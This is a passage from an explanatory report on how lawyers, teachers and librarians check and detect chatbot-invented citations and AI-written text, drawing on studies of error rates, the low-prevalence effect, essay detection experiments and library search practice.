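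To check a claim, participants usually opened the source and searched for the chatbot's words. The person with the quotations searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed "theory" and found the passage. Others gave up searching because the chatbot had reworded the source or they could not remember its exact phrase. One participant followed a chatbot's link to a paper on Consensus, a site for finding research papers, and discarded the paper because the site wrongly labelled it a systematic review. The chatbot had called it a "study", but the participant trusted the site more.

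A few people compared answers from two chatbots. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, and this fits the result in Yazan and colleagues' quiz, but two systems that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. Searching the web has a similar problem. Seymour and colleagues' students often checked Copilot's answers with the kind of search engine they believed it had used to write them.

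With only sixteen participants, the study cannot show how common any of this is. Thinking aloud reveals only decisions that people are aware of making, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe most quick decisions not to check. The study is therefore better evidence on why people check than on why they don't.

### When a check is worth its cost

One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents checked more when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. A simple rule captures most of this. Check an item when

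*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one (the hit rate), *H* is the harm that finding it would avoid, and *c* is the cost of the check. Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* gives *H* > *c* / (*p* × *d*). The right-hand side is the average cost of finding one error, so checking pays if letting an error through would cost more than that.

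Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, provide values of *p* for legal citations. The three Princeton researchers gave 92 prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They modelled the prompts on real court filings that contained invented cases, and looked up the resulting citations, more than 8,000 in all, in two legal databases. A citation counted as invented if no such case existed or if the name belonged to a different case. With five minutes for each citation and a check that never fails, the costs are:

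| Model | Invented citations | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 20 minutes |
| Best GPT-4o release (2024) | 1.23% | 407 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 6.57% | 76 minutes |

With GPT-3.5, almost anyone who cared about the text should have checked it. With the best GPT-4o release, finding one invented case takes nearly seven hours, which is worthwhile for a lawyer who could face sanctions but perhaps not for someone who only wants a rough idea of the law. The rate later rose to 6.57%, so a habit formed with one version can be wrong for the next. GPT-5.1 was the newest model tested, and rates for models released in 2026 could be much higher or lower.

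Even if the error rate per citation is low, a document with many citations can have a high chance of containing a fake. If a brief has 20 citations and errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented case is about 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. In practice errors probably cluster, which would lower these figures and make it sensible to check a few citations first and check more if one fails. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to verify. This raises both *c* and the number of checks.

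Five minutes per citation is an assumption, and probably too low for invented citations. If confirming a real case takes five minutes but ruling out an invented one takes 30, each figure in the last column rises by 25 minutes. That more than doubles the time needed to find one invented case for GPT-3.5, but is a small increase proportionally for GPT-4o. Time spent on false alarms would be extra.

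The measured rates are also a lower bound on errors, since Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that fail to support the claim. Checking that the cited cases exist cannot catch those errors or reveal a relevant case that the text leaves out (*d* = 0 for both). *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in a legal draft indicates what is missing, so the only way to find out is to redo the research.

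The value of *H* depends on whose harm is counted. A person who files a brief without checking its citations saves five minutes per citation but leaves the checking to the opposing lawyers, the clerks and the judge. The filer may be applying the rule correctly to their own harm, even though the total harm is many times what would justify a check.

### Why people miss rare errors

The rule treats the hit rate as fixed, but people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the first experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

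If those miss rates applied to references, rare fakes would take longer to find, both because there are fewer of them and because checkers would miss more of them. If 1% of citations are invented and each citation takes five minutes to check, a checker who misses 7% of the fakes needs about 538 minutes to find one, while a checker who misses 30% needs about 714.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only one attempt increased detection. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but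 it also increased false alarms.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in criterion, meaning that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* considers whether searchers give up too early or whether an item has to look more like a target before it gets their attention, and favours the second explanation for moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 participants do searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

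Automation complacency is monitoring a system less carefully because it has usually worked. Automation bias is the broader tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) links automation bias to time pressure and mental overload, which are normal for a teacher or a clerk. People are complacent when they check less than the risk and the stakes justify, or check without paying attention. Checking a reliable system less often can be reasonable, because the rule calls for fewer checks when *p* falls.

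There is little evidence on either effect when people check text. The low-prevalence experiments used letters, road hazards, luggage and medical images, and none asked people to find false references. The academic who stopped after one quotation looks like a case of complacency, but that is only one person. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, people were about as likely to check the last question as the first, but the quiz had only six questions and the chatbot was wrong too often to make anyone complacent.

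There is better evidence that people miss errors in text even when their task is to review it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The result does not show that the doctors missed errors because they were rare. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same false references, mixed with a few true ones for one group and many for the other.

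The effect seems most likely to carry over to someone who skims a reference list for entries that look odd, since that is also a visual search. A clerk who looks up every citation should be less affected, because an empty search result is hard to overlook. But a search for an invented case often returns a real one with a similar name, and after a hundred genuine citations the clerk may be too ready to accept it as a match.

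## How teachers judge student work

Teachers usually come across false content while grading. They read an essay to judge how well the student understands the subject, and look up a source only if something prompts them to. Most experiments on teachers instead test how well they can tell, from reading alone, whether a chatbot wrote an essay.

### Judging an essay by reading it

In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues gave 89 trainee teachers four short English essays each, two by students and two by ChatGPT. The trainees recognised 45% of the ChatGPT essays and 54% of the student essays, about as well as they would have done by guessing. Yet they were about 77% sure of their answers on average, on a scale where 50% meant a guess.

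In a second experiment, 200 experienced teachers recognised 73% of the student essays but only 38% of the ChatGPT ones, and felt about 80% sure. Their answers depended heavily on how good the essay was:

| Share of essays that experienced teachers called AI-written | Weak essays | Good essays |
|---|---|---|
| Written by students | 17% | 37% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 11% | 64.5% |

Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude that the teachers had a rough idea of what a typical chatbot essay looks like, but did not realise that ChatGPT will write a poor essay if asked. The teachers showed some skill with good essays, though they also suspected that ChatGPT had written more than a third of the good student essays. The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because every teacher saw the same two ChatGPT essays, one weak and one good. The 64.5% may reflect that one essay as much as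 the teachers' skill.

In early 2023, Waltzer, Cox and colleagues showed 69 high school teachers and 140 students six pairs of short essays, each with one essay by a student and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was ChatGPT's (*Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays*, 2023). Teachers were right 70% of the time and students 62%. Neither confidence nor experience with ChatGPT predicted how well people did, and English teachers did no better than teachers of other subjects. People made more mistakes when the student's essay was well written. According to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, many teachers said they had guessed that the better essay was the chatbot's.

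The chatbots in these experiments are long out of date, but later results are similar. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Average accuracy was 58% for texts used to judge their author, such as application statements, essays and manuscripts. In one of these studies, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In another, 60 trainee teachers sorted essays correctly 49.9% of the time.

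Only two of the 24 text results in Ramos's review were clearly better than chance, but the review uses a strict test. It counts each reader as one observation, however many texts they judged, so a small study can hardly ever meet that standard. For example, two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy degree recognised 97% and 99% of AI-written statements, but their result does not count as clearly better than chance.

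Admissions officers at a US master's program were about as good at spotting AI-written essays as the teachers were in 2023. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five officers rate up to 100 real application essays each, about half of them AI-written according to the detection software GPTZero. The officers' AUC, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, was 0.70, so an officer shown a random AI essay and a random human one would pick out the AI essay about 70% of the time. The teachers also scored 70% on Waltzer and colleagues' test with pairs, which measures essentially the same thing. Chatbots improved a great deal between the two studies, but readers also had three years to get used to them.

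In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) asked 28 clinicians who teach at Imperial College London to think aloud while judging whether a student or AI had written each of four reflections on hospital placements. Depending on the topic, the clinicians correctly identified between 36% and 64% of the AI reflections and between 64% and 86% of the student ones. Most of them took any mistake as a sign of a student because they assumed AI does not make mistakes. They disagreed about other clues, such as long sentences, which some took as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a student.

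A teacher who believes that AI makes no mistakes would have trouble identifying an invented reference. They would take the error as evidence that the student did the work, when it should prompt them to check.

### A blind test with real exams

In all of these experiments, people knew that some of the texts might come from AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested exam markers without telling them. In the summer of 2023, they submitted 63 answers by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of invented students. Real students submitted 1,134 answers. The markers flagged four of the AI answers for any kind of poor practice or misconduct. On average, the AI answers scored about half a degree class higher than the students' answers.

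The department had told markers to watch for answers that seemed too good for an undergraduate in a timed exam, for material the course had not taught, and for citations that did not fit the claims. They reported few cases, and in some of these they mentioned obscure literature or references that did not seem to exist. But the exams did not require a reference list, and Scarfe and colleagues told GPT-4 not to write one, so a marker who wanted to check a source usually had only a surname and a year from the text to search for.

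The markers may have suspected more answers than the low figure shows, because a suspicion counted as a detection only if it went through the university's formal procedure. A marker with only a hunch may not have thought it worth reporting. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that academics may hold back from reporting suspicions because they have no independent way to confirm that AI wrote an answer.

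This is also why official counts of misconduct cases are a poor measure of how much AI writing students hand in. At Reading, such a count would have included at most four of the 63 AI scripts.

### Readers who recognise AI text

Some people who often use chatbots for writing are very good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half from publications such as the *New York Times* and half written by chatbots given the same headlines. Four readers who never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance, labelling 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. Five who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on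 only one of 300 articles.

This seems to conflict with Waltzer and colleagues, who found no benefit from experience with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was three months old when they ran their test, so hardly anybody had much experience. Russell and colleagues noticed that one early participant was nearly perfect, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four were also good at the task, but five people who weren't chosen at random cannot show how common the skill is among teachers who use chatbots.

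The vote was also much more reliable than individual readers. One reader, who took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, caught 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers told the model to write more like a person. Another wrongly labelled 30% of the human-written articles in one batch as AI-written. A school would therefore need several good readers for each essay. Judging by the rates Russell and colleagues paid, each reading took roughly four to eight minutes, so five readings would take 20 to 40 minutes of staff time per essay.

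Teachers can probably get better at recognizing AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to tell AI-written from human-written passages in pairs, and told half of them after each pair whether they were right. The people who got this feedback became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Those who got none made the most mistakes when they felt most sure. In *DEDICAITE*, a preprint on scholars judging student and ChatGPT texts, written instructions raised the hit rate of scholars outside the humanities from 59% to 75%.

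In ordinary marking, teachers get no feedback on whether they have identified AI-written work correctly. Nobody tells them when they accept an AI-written essay as a student's own, and when they suspect a student, an honest denial sounds the same as a false one. Years of marking may therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

Recognising AI text is also of limited help in finding false content, because knowing who or what wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is true. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers seldom used it as a clue. The readers relied mostly on vocabulary and sentence structure. In 22% of their explanations, they commented on how natural the quotations sounded, which was the closest they came to checking content. One complained that every expert in an article spoke in the same way. A teacher who can spot unnatural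 quotations would know which ones to look up first, but would still have to confirm whether they were real.

### Invented references as evidence

Unlike a suspicious style, a reference that a teacher cannot find is evidence that other people can check. A colleague can repeat the search to confirm the result, and the student can answer the charge by producing the article.

The University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and then had to check every reference the chatbots supplied. Of 456 references, 47% had at least one fabricated element, usually the year, issue or volume. In an average essay, about 26% of the references had a wrong title. So perhaps a fifth of all the references had a correct title but some other false detail, and a teacher who searched only for titles would have missed those errors.

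The 47% is therefore not the share of references that a chatbot made up entirely, and a wrong volume number alone would be poor evidence against a student. The models are also old now. Sevryugina and Vargas (2025) presented results from the project in spring 2025 in *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature*, and *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* notes that web search has since reduced the problem of invented references.

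Two other findings from Michigan may stay true for longer. The references were more accurate for famous general journals, such as those in the *Nature* family, than for the specialist chemistry journals that mattered most to the courses. Also, only 58% of the real references were relevant to the essay, according to the library's post, although the summary on Sevryugina's page on the same site gives about three-quarters. With either figure, fewer than half of the references the chatbots supplied were both accurate and relevant.

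The University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence*, an engineering lecturer's account of a marking problem, shows what checking relevance involves. Students were given values, such as cell density, for a computer model of oxygen spreading through engineered tissue. They had to find a published source that supported each value and quote the passage. Most did this properly, but a few cited papers that did not seem to exist, and others cited real papers but gave quotations that were not in them.

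The lecturer found that a missing paper was often quick to spot but a false quotation took longer. The marker has to open the paper, search for the wording, and then look for the same claim in other words. If the paper is a scanned image, the marker can't search it and has to read it instead. An engineer has to judge whether the source supports the number, which matters here because a wrong value changes where the model predicts that cells will run out of oxygen.

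This assignment had fewer than 20 references per student. The lecturer doubts that anyone could check a thesis with more than 100 references, and recommends checking a sample of them and asking students to include a link to each source.

Nobody seems to have timed teachers as they check references. As a rough estimate, if 30 students cite 15 sources each and each source takes five minutes to check, the figure used earlier for legal citations, a teacher would need 37.5 hours to find out whether all the sources exist. The Michigan students often spent more than an hour checking their references and fitting the chatbot's text into their own, so a teacher who repeated that work for the whole class could easily spend a week on it. These checks would cover only whether the sources exist and have correct bibliographic details, not whether they support the claims.

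Practice may make checking somewhat faster. In *Participatory Co-Design and Evaluation of a Novel Approach* (2025), staff who marked coursework that openly combined AI and student writing found it slow at first and faster once they knew the format. But they were assessing who had contributed what, which is a different task from looking up sources.

### Teaching students to check

If checking references takes a teacher a week and each student an hour, it makes sense to ask the students to do it. Pratama (2025), in *Training Students to Identify and Correct Fabricated References in ChatGPT-Generated Literature Reviews*, tested a three-hour online class for Indonesian university students. They wrote a four-paragraph literature review with AI tools before the class, citing at least eight journal articles, and another on a new topic immediately afterwards. On average, the number of invented or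 unverifiable references per essay fell from 2.26 to 0.67, and the number from reputable journals rose from 4.0 to 6.7.

That is a large improvement, but the study has serious limits. Pratama recruited through Instagram. Of 139 applicants, 50 got a place, 34 came and 27 completed both essays, so the results come from unusually willing students. The study had no comparison group, and a test on the same day cannot show whether students still check a month later.

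It is also unclear whether the students learned to check references. The class covered how to do this, but it also introduced them to Elicit, Consensus and SciSpace, AI tools that help people find research papers. A student who switched from asking ChatGPT for references to using one of these tools would cite fewer invented papers even without checking any. Pratama could have tested whether students had learned to check by giving them a list of real and invented references and counting how many of each they marked as false.

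Students at the University of Michigan had a library lecture on invented references, instructions to verify and correct their bibliographies, and feedback on their drafts. Fabricated references still appeared in the final essays in 49% of student reports. The University of Michigan Library suggests time pressure, overconfidence and loss of interest as possible reasons. Most of these students presumably knew how to check a reference, since the assignment was largely about doing that. A class that teaches the method may do little for students who already know it but don't finish checking their references.

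### Wrongful accusations

A teacher who accuses an honest student does more harm than one who misses an invented reference and gives a better grade than the student deserves. The experiments suggest that students who write well are most at risk of a false accusation. In the study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, teachers suspected AI had written 37% of the good student essays and 17% of the weak ones. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* (2025), a teaching assistant reported an essay because part of it was "posh" and seemed too advanced for a first-year student.

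A teacher's suspicion that AI wrote an essay is more likely to be right when more students use AI. Among good essays, experienced teachers correctly identified 64.5% of those written by AI and wrongly suspected 37% of those written by students. At those rates, if AI wrote one in ten good essays, only about 16% of the teachers' suspicions would be right. If it wrote half of them, about 64% would be.

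The higher figure may now be closer to the truth in some places. Isley and colleagues estimate that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-written, although the program had banned it. A teacher's suspicions may therefore be right more often than in 2023, even if the teacher is no better at telling the difference. But more than a third of the accusations would still fall on students who had done the work, and knowing that AI use is common does not help a teacher identify those students.

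Teachers who suspect AI use can also lower a student's grade without making an accusation. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to grade the same Chinese course paper on online education. Each teacher also saw a report from a fictitious AI detector. When the report showed 7% AI content, the average grade was 73.3 out of 100. When it showed 87%, the average was 60.6, and when it also marked four sentences in red, the average was 51.6. The marked sentences were stock phrases with no obvious errors. When the report showed 7%, red marking made no clear difference to the grade.

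The experiment used only one paper, written by the researchers, and two extreme detector scores, and few of the teachers had used a detector before. In ordinary grading, a teacher who sees a score of 40% may react much less. Still, all the teachers were grading the quality of the same paper. They also rated its logical structure lower when the detector gave it a high score, though detector scores don't measure whether an argument is logical. Du and colleagues recommend that teachers judge the work independently of the detector's report, which they could easily do by reading the essay first.

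Admissions officers may also penalize applicants for suspected AI use without telling them. The program that Isley and colleagues studied did not use detectors or investigate anyone, but each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for several hundred other facts about the application. In the rating experiment, officers gave lower scores to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero classified the essays as AI-written. Applicants whose own writing sounds like a chatbot's therefore probably face part of this penalty, with no chance to deny using AI.

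Researchers disagree about whether detectors are biased against people writing in a second language. Du and colleagues cite work in which detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writing far more often than native writing. Isley and colleagues found no such difference with GPTZero, which flagged virtually none of the essays that American and foreign applicants wrote before ChatGPT. The studies used different detectors and essays, so a school can't assume that the more reassuring result applies to its own software.

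A reference that can't be found is a fairer basis for raising the matter with a student, although some real sources are hard to find in any index. In an exercise on CORA, an online collection of research assignments for teachers, students must try a second database or the journal's own website before deciding that a source does not exist. A teacher can do the same, or ask the student for a copy, which an honest student can provide in a few minutes.

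Even a reference known to be invented shows only that the student did not open the source. The student may have copied it from a published paper, as hundreds of researchers did with the phantom reference that Harzing traced, or may have used a chatbot with permission and not finished checking its references. The Michigan students were allowed to use one, and a teacher who treated every fabricated reference as fraud would have accused about half of them.

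## How librarians establish that a source does not exist

A librarian who can't find a source can't ask the patron for a copy, as a teacher could ask a student, because the patron is the one looking for it. In 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. Dave Grabarek, a librarian there, could not find it in the print or digital versions of the journal or in online indexes, so he asked a colleague on the reference desk for help. Nothing about the reference looked wrong, since the journal and issue were real and the supposed author was a noted scholar of American legal history.

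### The steps of a search

Librarians often start by searching for the exact title. The University of Nebraska Medical Center advises readers to put it in quotation marks in Google or Google Scholar, which limits the results to pages with those exact words. This takes seconds, but a single wrong word in the reference can hide a real article. An empty result therefore calls for another search with looser wording. Ojala (2026), in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, repeats this tip from a discussion list for medical librarians and warns that it can fail, particularly if an author took the false citation from Google Scholar.

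For a book, the next step is to search library catalogues. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that he looks for the title in his own library's catalogue and then in WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. If neither lists it, he gets suspicious. A real zine or broadcast may have no entry in WorldCat, but an ordinary published book should have one. Duke Law's *This Citation Does Not Exist* (2023) also recommends Google Books for books and a library's own article search for articles.

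The best evidence of whether an article exists is the journal itself. A published issue has a complete table of contents, and if another article fills the cited pages, the missing one can't be there. Information Matters' *AI Hallucinations in Academic Research* describes an undergraduate who wanted an article she had seen cited in a research paper. The reference had a volume, an issue and page numbers, but no DOI. The librarian suspected an indexing problem, then checked the issue and found no such article. Waite, the hospital librarian who found 12 invented references in a list of 14, began the same way.

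This check rules out the reference as written, but the citing author may have got the year or volume wrong, so the librarian also looks at what the supposed author has published. In Virginia, the reference librarian read the endnotes of the scholar's other books in case the scholar had cited the article there, while Grabarek went through printed bibliographies.

An author's publication list can also show what a false reference was based on. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe a Google Scholar alert to the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac about a citation in a dental journal. Cabanac didn't recognise the cited paper, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. A librarian who found the preprint would have to ask whether it was what the requester wanted.

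The Virginia search ended when the reference librarian went back to the only page that cited the article, a 300-word history piece on a news aggregator site. The prose was repetitive and the last paragraph seemed disconnected from the rest, as in ChatGPT samples the librarian had seen. Only one of the piece's three scholarly sources was real. The librarian wrote afterwards that reading the page carefully should have been the first step. That would have been much quicker than searching printed bibliographies, but style is better evidence after several searches have failed to find the reference.

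Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at Michigan State University Libraries, explained in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that she can't definitively prove an article doesn't exist. She can tell the requester where she would expect to find it if it were real, and that it isn't there. MBZUAI's university library advises readers on its help page, *ChatGPT gave me some citations, but I can’t find them, what now?*, that if a source doesn't turn up in trusted databases, they should assume it may not exist and not use it.

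### Why the search for a missing item has no natural end

To show that a source doesn't exist, a librarian would have to search everywhere it could be, under every form the reference could have taken, whereas one good record is enough to show that it does. People garble references in ways that are hard to predict. A patron once asked the Virginia librarian for "Chicago in Black and White" and turned out to want Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. Ojala mentions an 1887 paper on dysentery whose Czech title someone mistook for the author's name. The error lasted until 1938, and anyone who looked for other works by "O. Uplavici" before then would have found no such person, although the paper was real.

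Invented references look a lot like garbled references to real sources. *Hallucinated Citation Analysis* (Watson, 2025), a study of sources in student papers at the University of Mississippi, found that most of the invented ones were remixes of real authors, titles and publications. Each real part a librarian finds is another reason to keep looking for the source.

How much an empty search proves depends on how many real items the search would have found, and on how common invented ones are. Let *q* be the share of requests that are for invented items and *s* the share of real items that the search finds. If the search never returns an invented item, the chance that an item is invented after one empty search is

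*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)).

With made-up but plausible numbers, this gives:

| Requests for invented items | After an empty search that finds 95% of real items | After an empty search that finds 50% of real items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 18% |

Marcyk told WKAR that before ChatGPT she could be relatively certain that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, even if it was hard to access. Her situation then matches the top row, where an empty search nearly always means that the search has failed. In the bottom row, the same empty search of a good catalogue probably means that the source was invented. A second search adds evidence only if it covers material the first didn't, since a pamphlet too obscure for one catalogue is probably missing from others too.

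Researchers who assume that a reference was invented because they can't find it can be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. A re-audit of 50 surveys, using reference lists taken from their source files, put the fabrication rate at about 0.14%. Software errors in extracting and classifying references accounted for nearly all of the original figure.

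### Records that exist in only one place

It is hardest to establish that a source does not exist when the source is an archival document. A published book usually has copies in several libraries and entries in several catalogues, but there may be only one copy of a letter, in a folder whose contents nobody has listed one by one. An archivist's search for it therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table, where finding no entry proves little. Vergano's *Scientific American* article *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* quotes Sarah Falls, who is in charge of researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia: "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

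The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs some of the world's most used research archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. An invented platform, such as the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository" that Vergano mentions, is fairly easy to dismiss. A letter supposedly in a real collection is harder to dismiss, because the reference may be an incomplete citation of a real document, or the document may be in another institution. The ICRC suggests looking into the administrative history of such a reference, which is slow work for a specialist.

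Many chatbots now search the web, and Tay found that a paid version of ChatGPT sometimes identified the phantom Williamson article as fake. The ICRC's statement that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists is therefore too strong for current systems. But ChatGPT relied on a social media post that exposed the article, and such a post is unlikely to exist for a letter that was never in a particular archive box.

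### How many requests are for invented sources

Falls told Vergano that her library estimates ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and that some of these include invented citations. The share of questions that ask for something that doesn't exist could therefore be well below 15%. It could also be higher, since patrons can paste a chatbot's reference into an email they wrote themselves. Falls did not explain how the library arrived at the estimate. If staff judged by style, the estimate has the same weaknesses as any judgment of that kind. Other outlets repeat this figure more than any other, including Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* (2025) and Futurism, but it comes from one library.

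Other reports describe requests for non-existent references without counting them. WKAR reports that these requests are increasing. Ojala expected them to decline as people learned about the problem, but wrote in spring 2026 that they "keep coming". Kristan has received them since late 2022, and told 404 Media that they increased in the summer of 2025, after newspapers printed an AI-generated reading list that included books that don't exist.

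*When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, a study by Jinio and Lastimosa published by the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, analysed 19 comments that library workers posted on Reddit in April 2026. One of its four themes was "verification and repair", and Jinio and Lastimosa conclude that AI is shifting librarians' work towards slowly correcting plausible errors. The comments came from academic, public, science and archival libraries, so the experience isn't confined to one kind of institution. But Jinio and Lastimosa started the threads themselves, and people with a complaint were probably more likely to reply. Nineteen comments also can't show how much time the work takes.

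Some libraries report that the problem has eased. Tay wrote in 2025 that invented references no longer seemed to be a serious issue at his institution, though he saw many complaints from librarians elsewhere. RPI's *I can’t find the citations that ChatGPT gave me*, a library help page last updated in November 2025, describes false citations as less of a problem now that the major chatbots can search the web. These reports and the others could both be accurate, since students with access to good academic search tools may bring fewer false references than members of the public who use a free chatbot for family history.

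Interlibrary loan, through which libraries borrow items or get copies from one another, would provide the best evidence, because its staff routinely handle requests for specific items. Nobody seems to have published counts of interlibrary loan requests for invented sources, or timed how long librarians spend on such sources. Laird, Marrese and Williams (2025) invited academic library workers to take two surveys on how common these requests are, one for interlibrary loan staff and one for reference staff. The surveys were due to close in September 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

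Even an accurate count of requests for invented items would understate the work they cause, because librarians search longer for items that don't exist. Suppose a librarian gives up after five searches, and each search has an 80% chance of finding a real item. Real items then take 1.25 searches on average, while invented ones always take five. If one request in ten is for an invented item, those requests take up about 31% of all searches. Falls told Vergano that her library would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably tell users that it must limit the time it spends on verification.

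### False entries in the search tools

The calculations so far assume that an invented item never turns up in a search. That used to be nearly true of library catalogues, but Google Scholar now often returns entries for invented items. When Google Scholar indexes a paper, it extracts the references and tries to match each one to a document it already has. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone and mark it "[citation]". The entry typically has no abstract or link to a full text, but it can still build up a citation count.

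Google Scholar's *Search Help* defines "[citation]" entries as articles that other scholarly articles have referred to but that Google hasn't found online. Such an entry is therefore evidence that somebody cited the work, but only weak evidence that the work exists. Many of the entries are for real works, such as books that exist only in print. *Google Scholar: Stray citations*, a page on Harzing's website, explains that others are duplicates, which appear when an author misspells a name or gives the wrong volume for a real paper.

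Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Scholar Citations Cannot Be Removed* includes an older explanation from Google that a citation entry in Google Scholar indicates that a book "exists, or existed, somewhere in the world". This was a reasonable assumption when almost every reference came from someone who had at least seen the work, but it is much less safe now.

A high citation count doesn't prove that a source exists. Tay found that some of the 43 papers citing the phantom Williamson article were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Those papers were so poor that the dates may be wrong, but human copying could easily have started the chain of citations. Heiss, an instructor who traced bogus sources from student papers, told Rolling Stone that each time, Google Scholar showed dozens of published articles that relied on slight variations of the same invented studies.

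Researchers who count false references face the same difficulty. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a reference as real if it had a "[citation]" entry with at least three citations, so that an invented reference could not pass merely because Google had indexed the one paper that cited it. But the Williamson phantom would pass easily, so their method misses the invented references that have spread furthest. They also measured how often references exist in Google Scholar only as citations by other papers. That rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of these references are to real works that are not online, but that alone would not explain a sudden rise.

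False entries can reach library systems too. Tay describes journal platforms that attach a library link to every reference in an article. A reader who clicks the link next to an invented reference sees what looks like a normal catalogue record, with a button to request the item through interlibrary loan. Library staff then receive the request in the same form as any other.

Librarians can switch off "[citation]" entries in Google Scholar's results, though this also hides some real works. They can also use OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, two large indexes that, as far as Tay can tell, don't create entries for references they can't match. These indexes may instead match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and wrongly count it as a citation of that paper. According to Google Scholar, a correction usually takes six to nine months or longer to appear, even after the source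 website has fixed its data.

### Patrons who trust the chatbot

A patron who hears that a source doesn't exist may not believe it. Alison Macrina, director of the Library Freedom Project, told 404 Media about early results from a survey on how AI is affecting libraries. Librarians reported that patrons increasingly trusted their preferred chatbot, and that some became defensive when a librarian questioned its recommendations. Macrina gave no numbers, and the reports are librarians' impressions of their patrons. Gizmodo attributes a similar observation to Falls, but Vergano doesn't quote Falls saying it. The ICRC tells readers that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information, which suggests that some people have thought it was.

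Not everyone reacts this way. The psychologist who had asked Waite for two articles was just disappointed. Patrons can also have good reasons to doubt a librarian. Until recently, a failed search usually meant that the item was somewhere else, so patrons were often right to ask for another look. The chatbot also gave them an author, a title and page numbers, while the librarian can offer only a list of places where the item wasn't. If a patron searches Google Scholar and finds a "[citation]" entry, it will look like proof that the librarian was wrong.

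The journal's table of contents is probably the most persuasive evidence that an article does not exist, because the patron can open the issue and see a different article on the cited pages. Librarians often have no comparable evidence that an archival record does not exist.

### Why librarians catch what others miss

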